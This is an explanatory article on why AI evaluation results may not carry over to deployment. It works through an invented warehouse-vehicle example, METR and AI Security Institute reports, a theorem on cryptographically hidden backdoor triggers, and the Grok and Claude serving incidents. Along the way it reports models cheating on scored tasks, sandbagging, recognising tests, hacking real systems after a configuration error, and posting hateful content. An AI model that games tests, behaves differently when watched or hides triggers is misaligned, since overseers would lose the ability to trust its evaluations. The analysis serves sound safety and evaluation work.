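# Residual unknowns in AI evaluation: deployment context, physical behaviour and attestation

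## From a test result to a claim about a system in use

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an artificial intelligence system can do, how it tends to behave, or what harm it could cause. An evaluation report records how the system behaved under conditions the evaluators chose, but most readers want to know how a copy of it will behave in one particular office, hospital or warehouse. However careful the testing was, the evidence leaves some questions that matter to these readers unanswered, and those questions are residual unknowns.

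A model is a set of trained weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training) and the code needed to run them. A system is a model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and any machine it controls. Few people use a bare model. *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of how companies and governments test general-purpose models, reports that users often get a "filtered" model, with added components that can change the output for a given input. Deployment means putting a system into operational use. The deployment context is the customer's configuration of the system, plus the people, tasks and working conditions around it.

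Developers write many evaluation reports themselves, and some hire outside firms to run tests. Governments also run tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy blog, counts 11 jurisdictions with a public institute that evaluates AI models. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Relying parties are the people and organisations that act on a report: companies and governments deciding whether a model should be released, regulators, and businesses that build on the model or buy a product containing it.

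The people who make a claim about a system and the people who rely on it know different things. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that developers often lack information about how others may use their system. Deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer never considered.

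Many evaluations are synthetic tests, which use constructed prompts, simulated users or simulated surroundings instead of observing real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method between the two, which starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The evaluators cut each conversation off partway, let the new model write the next reply, and audit that reply. This gives them realistic situations without having to invent each one. The method is hardest to apply when a model uses tools, because the evaluators may have to rebuild the databases and files that the tools read and alter.

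### An invented example

In this invented example, a supplier builds a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse. A worker types an order, such as "take the pallet in bay 14 to dock 3". A language model interprets the order, picks a route and decides at each junction whether to go on, slow down or wait. Conventional control software turns those decisions into steering and braking. The supplier's evaluators test the system on 3,000 simulated trips in which workers cross its path, and it passes every one. They conclude in their report that the vehicle gives way to people. A food distributor buys twelve, and its safety manager has to decide whether the vehicles may share aisles with staff.

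### Unknowns, risks and error bars

The safety manager faces three sorts of uncertainty, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

An error bar shows how far a measured quantity might be off because the test was finite. If the vehicle's true failure rate in the simulator is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 0.1% for 3,000 trips. So after 3,000 trips without a failure, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, provided the trips were independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports the same calculation for a rule that an agent never broke in 456 runs, which were repeats of only 114 tasks. Treating the runs as independent gives an overly optimistic upper bound of 0.66%, while counting tasks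 gives about 2.6%.

Residual risk is a hazard that someone has identified and estimated, and that remains after protective measures. NIST defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a phrase it takes from an international vocabulary of risk management. In the warehouse, a worker might step out from behind a rack too close for the vehicle to stop. The supplier fits a laser scanner, caps the speed in aisles, and estimates that one such collision will still happen in ten million trips. That estimate may be poor, but the supplier has named the hazard and given a number that others can dispute.

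Suppose the distributor wants its stock-control software to write the orders instead of a person. Whether the vehicle would still give way to people is a residual unknown, because nobody has tried it and the 3,000 trips contain no information about it. Another 27,000 trips of the same kind without a failure, making 30,000 in all, would shrink the error bar by a factor of ten but would not answer the question. A different test might answer it, or might identify a hazard and give an estimate of it. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

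"Residual unknown" is a descriptive term, not an established standard, and related terms are also unsettled. *Organising Trajectory Evidence* uses "the residual" to cover runs in which no method found a fault, obligations the evidence does not establish, and requirements nobody has yet discovered. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses "residual uncertainty" for what commanders must still manage when they decide whether to field a system. Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole systems, assessors should record "residual risk" either as an upper bound or as an explicit abstention, never silently as zero. A residual unknown would be recorded as an abstention.

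### Five premises

To get from "the system passed these tests" to "the system will behave acceptably here", the safety manager has to accept five premises:

1. The tests measured what the evaluators claim they measured.
2. The customer's configuration does not change the relevant behaviour.
3. The customer's users, tasks and conditions resemble those in the tests.
4. Machines and surroundings respond as they did in the simulation.
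5. The system now running is the system that the evaluators tested.

Even with all five in place, the conclusion still carries the uncertainty of the original result. It also assumes that the evaluators' pass mark is acceptable to the customer. *R-BED* treats harm from behaviour that meets every claim as a separate pathway, since a vehicle can give way to everybody and still block a fire exit.

Doubts about the premises add up. If the safety manager is 90% confident in each of the five, the chance that all are true could be as low as 50%, and is about 59% if the premises are independent. These figures measure confidence in the argument, and the vehicle may behave well even if the argument fails. Any premise can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

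The first possible problem is measurement. Suppose the scoring script passes any trip in which the simulator logs no contact between the vehicle and a person. The vehicle passes several hundred trips without ever slowing down, because the simulated workers jump aside. It will behave the same way at the distributor's, where the staff can also jump aside, but it does not give way to people in either setting. The test lacks what NIST's *Measure*, the testing chapter of a playbook that accompanies the framework, calls construct validity, because it does not measure the concept it claims to measure. *Organising Trajectory Evidence* reports a real case in which a rule required an agent to check usage before refuelling. The evaluators found no violation in 181 runs where the rule applied, but in one of those runs the agent checked and then refuelled despite what the reading showed. *When Compliance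 Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, also says an evaluation can fail because the measured event does not represent the claimed capability.

Even with the scoring repaired, the customer's settings can invalidate the test result. The distributor adds a line to the model's standing instructions saying that chilled goods must never wait. The model now treats a person in the aisle as a delay to a chilled order and edges past, although the model, the vehicle and the kind of workers around it are the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. Part of that difference is a measurement problem, because multiple-choice questions alone misrepresent how a model behaves when it answers freely. Part of it concerns configuration, because tests that query a model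 directly misjudge models that will work as agents, inside software that lets them take actions. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that even small changes to an application can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override built-in safety features.

The people giving the orders could also change while the settings stay the same. The orders in the simulation came from trained staff who wrote whole sentences. In December the distributor hires temporary workers, who type "b14 d3 asap". The model takes "d3" to mean aisle D3, which is reserved for people on foot, and sends the vehicle down it. Sensitivity to wording is a known weakness of language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

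A simulation can match a site's working conditions but not its physical response. For example, the simulation might have included damp floors like the distributor's, where moisture condenses near the freezer doors, but with a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.5 when the real value is 0.25. A vehicle that brakes from speed *v* as hard as the floor allows stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, that is about 0.4 metres in the simulator and 0.8 metres in the warehouse. The model makes the same decision at the same moment in both places, but the vehicle would hit a person standing 0.6 metres ahead only in the warehouse.

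Finally, the supplier sends out an overnight update that replaces the model with a cheaper one. The settings, staff and floor still match the tests, and the scoring was sound. The evaluation report is still accurate about the old system, but that system no longer runs on any of the twelve vehicles. The new model may be better or worse at giving way to people, and the safety manager cannot tell by watching a vehicle drive past that anything has changed. Attestation addresses this problem by providing a signed statement, which another party can check, about which software or hardware is in place.

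### The evaluation gap and NIST's measure 2.3

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict an AI system's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Over 100 experts wrote the report, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to three limitations.

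Many benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to test. For instance, a model may find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Good benchmark scores are also a weak guide to how a model behaves with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on examples) to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Nobody can design tests for every future failure, because the possible uses are too varied.

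Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This complicates the inference from test results to real use, because tests are a poor sample of a model's ordinary behaviour if it behaves differently when tested.

Of the five premises, these limitations concern measurement, configuration, and users and conditions. They have little to do with physical response and nothing to do with the identity of the running system. Someone could close the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe and still rely on a report about software other than what is running.

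NIST treats the same difficulty as a task for the organisation doing the testing. In Measure 2.3 of its framework, it asks for performance or assurance criteria to be "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and for the measures to be documented. NIST explains that tests on data sets and in computer simulation do not directly evaluate real-world effects and can only predict what might happen, based on an approximation of expected use. Its suggested actions include testing before deployment in conditions like the expected ones, testing regularly in conditions that nobody has optimised, and talking to the communities the system may affect. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it, so the wording may change.

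For the distributor, measure 2.3 would mean trials on its own damp floor, with its own instructions and temporary staff, before the vehicles share an aisle with anyone. Those trials would provide evidence on configuration, use and physical response together, and much better evidence than another month in the simulator. But NIST does not specify how similar the test and deployment conditions must be, and none of the nine actions it suggests under the measure checks that the deployed copy is the tested one. The last action, in which evaluators document the differences between the test setting and the deployment setting, is the most useful to a relying party. Each difference is a candidate for a residual unknown.

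## What evaluation reports leave open by their own account

Some evaluators already record differences of this kind, which can matter a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, often with the developer's cooperation. In one recent report, METR did not trust its main measurement, and in another it relied on developer statements it had not verified.

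### How to score a run in which the model cheated

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The main measure was the 50% time horizon. To calculate one, METR collects software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, mostly by paying people to do them. An AI agent attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against task length. In the usual form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

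1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, whatever β is, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The unit is human working time. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, and it fails about half of such tasks.

To fit the curve, METR needs a verdict of success or failure on every run. GPT-5.6 Sol made that difficult because it often cheated, which means that it raised its score by means the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

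| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of handling a cheated run requires an assumption that is hard to defend. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which is unknown because it didn't try. Counting it as a success treats cheating as skill. Discarding it assumes that the remaining tasks are a good guide to the missing ones, but METR lost all its data on several long tasks that way, and long tasks are needed to estimate a long time horizon precisely. As a result, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

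METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The error bars do not help in choosing between them. The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates, because it accounts for the uncertainty from using a limited set of tasks but assumes a fixed scoring rule.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and would not allow OpenAI to fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends little on METR's own tests.

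The scoring rule had hardly mattered seven months earlier, in METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR put the horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. An automated monitor had flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 by hand. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. Another tester, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its blog posts.

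METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A company therefore cannot assume that GPT-5.6 Sol will cheat on the company's code at the rate METR found.

### What the evaluators took on trust

In the Codex-Max report, METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and defend the resources to keep itself running without human help. Drawing that conclusion from the model's time horizon required facts that only OpenAI had, so METR sent OpenAI a list of questions and published a summary of the answers. METR did not independently verify the answers and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

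| METR assumed that | OpenAI stated that | METR uses this to argue that |
|---|---|---|
| training had not given the model a reason to hide information or mislead the test | it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | the model did not underperform on purpose, and its written reasoning is usable evidence |
| the model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering | capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and it had no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor | a model that misled METR would probably have left evidence |
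| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | it knew of nothing that contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | the score is not far below the model's best |
| the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and required some human oversight of security-critical work | tampering with the evidence is unlikely |
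| the assumptions behind METR's six-month forecast were reasonable | (confidential) | time horizons would stay below 20 hours |

METR's interpretation of the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes depends on these statements, though the measurement itself does not. If OpenAI had a technique that doubled the model's performance and forgot to mention it, the measurement would still be correct for METR's own set-up, but it would underestimate what the model could do, and the finding of an incremental improvement would be in doubt. Proposals such as AI Assurance Levels would grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Readers can already use METR's table to work out which conclusions fail if OpenAI was wrong.

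The forecast is the hardest part for an outsider to check. METR extrapolated past growth in time horizons six months forward and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable calculations would stay below 20 hours, and said that confidential information from OpenAI supported this limit. GPT-5.6 Sol came out two months after April, so it isn't a clean test of the forecast. Its result is still awkward for the forecast, because its horizon was either well under 20 hours or far above, depending on the scoring rule.

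METR also had to take OpenAI's word for which model it was testing. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that a version it had supplied on 7 November was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR's main results date from after the warning, and it sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

METR treats its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what a model can do in practice, because agents usually do worse in messy real settings. It mentions agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. An upper limit is useful to someone worried about dangerous capabilities, but a customer such as the food distributor's safety manager could misread the report as assurance of reliability, which would require a lower limit. Even on METR's own tasks,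 Codex-Max's success rate fell to 80% at a task length of only about half an hour.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (the models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not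 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If the risk is rated low because a model can't do much harm, the rating needs a new justification for each more capable model, however well the last one behaved. A rating based on proven safeguards would hold for as long as the safeguards kept working.

Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw them, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

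Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Anthropic also says that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

### A test network with nobody defending it

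Readers sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a sound evaluation. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network that testers attack). The institute had spent five months building the network and had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

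The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect performance in public use. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

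The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives its aim as finding out whether models can discover and exploit a route through a well-designed network by themselves. Switching the safeguards off was right for that purpose, and governments need the answer to judge what would happen if someone stole the model or got past its safeguards. A company that wants to know whether its own security staff would stop an attack needs a test that includes them.

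The set-up error is different because nobody chose it. More runs on the same faulty network would make the success rate more precise but would not measure how much the head start helped. The institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so applying the result to the public model means assuming that nothing relevant changed after the tests.

All three conditions made the attack easier. Other testing choices can make a model look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute found that the usual limits on computing power in tests lower measured capability, and that raising them changes which tasks an agent can solve.

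### How much a clean record shows

Twelve runs are too small a sample to be conclusive, even if all of them succeed. If the true success rate were 78%, all twelve would still succeed one time in twenty. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests in which nothing goes wrong.

For the warehouse vehicle, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% gave the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* after *n* clean trips. Taking logarithms turns that into a rule of thumb: *n* ln(1 − *p*) equals ln 0.05, which is very close to −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*. So the bound is

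*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If customers use the system 100,000 times a day, the test result is compatible with up to 300 failures a day. That does not make 300 failures likely, and the true number may be zero. The evaluators would need 300,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one failure a day.

Many published tests are far smaller than that. METR ran Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios in which a model might take a harmful action such as blackmail, and it never did. The approximation is poor for ten runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate of harmful action in each scenario. METR made no strong claim from these runs and described its sample as very limited.

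The formula also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction *s* of failures, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, and the bound rises to 3/(*sn*). METR's monitor for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) caught 79% of a set of artificial examples. With a detector that good, 1,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with 380 failures a day instead of 300. If a detector always misses some kind of failure, the clean runs put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

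Above all, the bound holds only if the trials are run under the same conditions as real use. The failure rate *p* is an average over some mixture of users, tasks and surroundings. Suppose a tenth of real uses happen in conditions missing from the tests. After 1,000 clean runs, the evaluators can say the system fails in at most 0.3% of the other nine tenths. They have no evidence about the remaining tenth, where it might fail every time. The upper bound for all uses is therefore 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or about 10.3%, which allows more than 10,000 failures a day. A million more clean runs under the same test conditions would still leave the bound just above 10%. Calculations of how far a driverless car must travel to demonstrate its safety also hold only if the test conditions match those of real use.

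### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states this problem as a theorem. In black-box evaluation, testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. Srivastava imagines a model with a hidden internal switch that some inputs, called triggers, turn on, making the model behave differently. Triggers make up a share *ε* of the test inputs and a larger share *δ* of the inputs in deployment. *L* is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

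Srivastava makes strong assumptions. On any input that is not a trigger, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The evaluators draw *m* test inputs at random, independently of each other, and have no access to inputs from real use. Now give them either the safe model or the one with the switch. However they turn their results into an estimate of the harm in use, their average error for at least one of the two models is at least

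(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

The last factor is the chance that no trigger appears in the tests. If none appears, both models produce the same results, so the evaluators must give the same estimate for both.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the warehouse vehicle's simulated orders was in shorthand like "b14 d3 asap", but 40% of its December orders are, and that the vehicle may fail on every shorthand order. The chance that 3,000 test trips included no shorthand is 97%. The true failure rate in December is either 0 or 40%, and tests without shorthand give the same results in both cases. A guess of 20% would be wrong by 20 percentage points either way. Srivastava's formula guarantees an error of at least 9.7 points, which is lower because the bound in the proof is loose by a factor of two. Srivastava's own example is a driverless car that meets hardly any snow in testing and then goes to an owner who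 lives somewhere snowy.

Instead of drawing tests at random, evaluators can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Srivastava's bound for this case, (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), contains *ε* where the bound for random tests has *δ*. With the warehouse numbers it is about 0.0002 percentage points, which is negligible. In the proof, the triggers are scattered so that no search method beats chance, and such triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in the tests.

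A trigger that is common in use can stay beyond a clever tester's reach only if someone hides it on purpose. Srivastava constructs such a trigger using a trapdoor function, which is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can turn on the unsafe behaviour at will, but no tester with realistic computing power can find an input that does so. This result depends on a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography, and it fails if the tester can compute the function in the forward direction.

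These results all concern the worst possible model, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such a switch. The theorem about random tests is the relevant one for most buyers, because a customer's work can easily differ from a test set even when nobody is hiding anything. The theorem with the secret key matters to someone who suspects sabotage.

### Repeated testing and access to internals

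Testing can still help, because evaluators who suspect a particular trigger can include it more often. About 3/*ε* random tests are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, which is 300,000 tests if one order in 100,000 is in shorthand. If the evaluators write half of the orders in shorthand, six tests are enough. The difficulty is in thinking of shorthand, and watching temporary workers type would probably help with that.

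Evaluators can also examine the model's internal activity. Srivastava considers a probe that uses this activity to detect whether the switch is on. Suppose the probe stays silent on 95% of ordinary orders and fires on 90% of triggers. If it fires on 39% of a day's orders, the true share of triggers is (0.39 − 0.05)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 40%. The safety manager would then know, before anyone had been hurt, that the vehicle spends much of its day in a state the tests barely covered.

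Srivastava also gives a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the total harm with a probe, but its proof mistakenly leaves out how often the probe fires when correcting for the probe's errors. If the probe is right 90% of the time, and 1% of inputs are triggers on which the model always fails, the corrected failure rate on triggers comes out at about 9% instead of 100%. The estimate of how common triggers are does not have this problem, but it requires a sample of inputs from real use.

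In practice, "access to internals" often means access to a company's records as well as to the model's workings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents found in such records. During some cyber evaluations, the testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the models connected to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

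That is a large reduction in what was unknown, and preparing material for an outsider helped bring it about. The wider scan was still imperfect. It found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew of, but a scan that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic has since given METR deeper access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

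METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell an improved model from a more careful one, and a traditional pre-release test does not provide that access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of a broader approach, covering AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since proposed to study developers' internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

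Real use also provides evidence about a model's risk. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of sabotage and agreed with it, although it found several of the supporting arguments weak and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

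## How a customer's configuration changes the system that was tested

METR and the AI Security Institute tested models in set-ups that they or the developers had chosen. A customer runs the same model in a different set-up and relies on the second premise, that this configuration does not change the relevant behaviour.

### Eight parts that can change under the same model name

The customer controls some of these parts, and the host (whoever runs the servers) controls others. The host may be the developer, a cloud company or the customer itself. The examples in the table come from the invented warehouse, and the last column assumes that the developer is the host.

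| Part | How a change can alter behaviour | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Chilled goods must never wait" makes a person in the aisle count as a delay | The full text, because it arrives with each request |
| Tools and permissions | A new tool that opens fire doors allows a mistake that was impossible in the tests | The description of each tool and the model's calls to it, but not what happens at the customer's end |
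| Connected data | An old floor plan shows a footpath as a vehicle aisle | Only the extracts that the customer's software sends |
| Memory | A saved note that bay 14 is "always clear" makes the model less cautious there weeks later | The notes that the customer's software sends, or all of them if the developer stores them |
| Filters | Without a check on destinations, a misread order for aisle D3 reaches the vehicle | Its own filters, but not the customer's |
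| Fine-tuning | Extra training on past orders changes the weights, and can change behaviour that the orders never mention | The training data and the new model, if the customer uses the developer's service |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights with fewer digits shifts the model's probabilities and can tip a close decision | The setting itself, which the customer may be unable to see |
| Serving software | A fault in the programs that route requests and pick each word spoils some answers | The software, though a fault in it may escape notice |

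If a customer downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer sees none of this unless the customer tells it.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and two open models on their own hardware. According to the log, OpenAI checked the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini against its usage policies before enabling it. OpenAI later warned them by email that their account was generating political campaign text, almost certainly because their safety test included requests for it. Meta and Mistral, which developed the open models, could not monitor the fine-tuned versions in this way.

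### Singapore's advice on testing whole systems

Testing the customer's set-up directly would avoid having to guess what each change does. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that evaluators almost everywhere test the model instead. In July 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute published a guide to testing systems, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*

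Singapore AISI wants evaluators to reach the system by the same route as its users, with the same tools, services and filters in place. They should reproduce the system's memory, including past sessions that may influence its current behaviour. Test versions of the outside services it depends on should connect and respond as the real ones do. The tests also have to be isolated enough not to disturb live systems.

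The last two requirements are hard to satisfy together. An evaluator testing whether the warehouse model will send a vehicle to the wrong bay can't safely let it rewrite the distributor's real stock records, so someone has to build an imitation of the database. If the real database sometimes returns an empty answer and the imitation never does, the test won't show how the model responds to one.

Singapore AISI does not list fine-tuning or numerical precision among the things to reproduce. A test through the same route that users take includes both anyway, because the requests go to the same weights on the same servers. The evaluators do not need to know the precision. However, the result applies to only one set-up, and Singapore AISI accepts that such results are hard to compare across deployments.

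The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, had already tried this kind of testing in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how it matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications served the organisations' own staff and five served outsiders. The foundation says almost all were already in production, mostly with a person checking the output.

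The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications that served outsiders. They mostly wrote test data for the particular use, and no participant had the right data at the start. They found that checking only final outputs might not be enough, and recommended checking intermediate steps too, which they considered necessary for agents.

The pilot's main purpose was to collect good practice, and these findings are about how to test. Its 17 applications, whose owners chose to take part, could not show how often a model that passed its own tests fails when a customer uses it. But even organisations with a working product and a specialist to help them had to make their own test data, which suggests that the developer's report did not cover what they needed to know.

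The regulator followed the pilot with voluntary testing guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, these at first covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. None of the four categories clearly covers a vehicle that fails to give way.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the software around it and mistakenly added discarded instructions to the ones Grok normally received. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without being asked, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot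 on X.

xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that it blamed. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

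Two of the three lines would look harmless in a customer-service bot's instructions. Matching a customer's tone is dangerous only when the tone is vile, so someone who read the instructions in advance could easily have approved them.

xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. An evaluation of that model would therefore have been as accurate on 8 July as on 6 July, and no help to anyone reading Grok's replies. xAI also said that it tests the complete bot, with its instructions and tools, before connecting a new model. Those tests were of a system without the extra lines. Here the developer was also the host and could see every setting, and it still found out from the bot's behaviour.

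xAI gave no figures for its experiments, and there is a competing explanation. A few days earlier it had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions, telling the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on played a part, which might explain why a few lines of text did so much.

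The New York Times tested Grok again as xAI revised its instructions, and The Decoder reports that by 11 July the answers had shifted to the political right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that changing such instructions can alter behaviour quickly without a full update. A week-old test can therefore be out of date even if the model is the same.

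### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in how the company served the models.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected only 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Amazon's and Google's cloud services offered a model with the same name, but the error peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and below 0.0004% on Google's.

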